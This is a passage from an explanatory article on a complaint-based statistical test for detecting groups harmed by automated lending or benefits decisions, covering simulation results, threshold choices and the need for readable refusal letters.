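|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people in good financial health | 638 | 1.70 times | 16,425 | 1.98 times |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 times | 9,977 | 1.89 times |
| Mostly people in poor financial health | 403 | 1.65 times | 4,629 | 1.76 times |

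Even when most complaints were about refusals that did not count as harms, the test usually identified a group that lenders had treated worse. With a stricter threshold, it identified groups that had suffered somewhat more, but it needed 11 to 26 times as many complaints. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low threshold and raising it later. Raising it does not invalidate the test.

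A faster test with only an approximate guarantee performed worse. When people in poor financial health complained most and the threshold was 1.6, the test raised an alarm after 271 complaints on average, but the groups it flagged had been harmed only 1.05 times as often as average. An agency that acted on such an alarm could spend months investigating a very small disparity.

These simulations show that the method can tolerate many unfounded complaints, but they don't show how people would really behave. An alarm is best treated, then, as a reason to check more of the group's cases. At the benefits agency, experts could re-decide 100 applications from minority-language speakers to get an error rate that doesn't depend on who complains.

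The method also works only if people know enough to complain. If the agency sends refusal letters only in the majority language, the group most likely to have a problem may be missing from the data. Letters that everyone can read, and that list the facts the system used, would help individual applicants and speed up the test. If half of the wrongly refused people appealed successfully instead of a fifth, the agency would have its 130 successful appeals in under four weeks.
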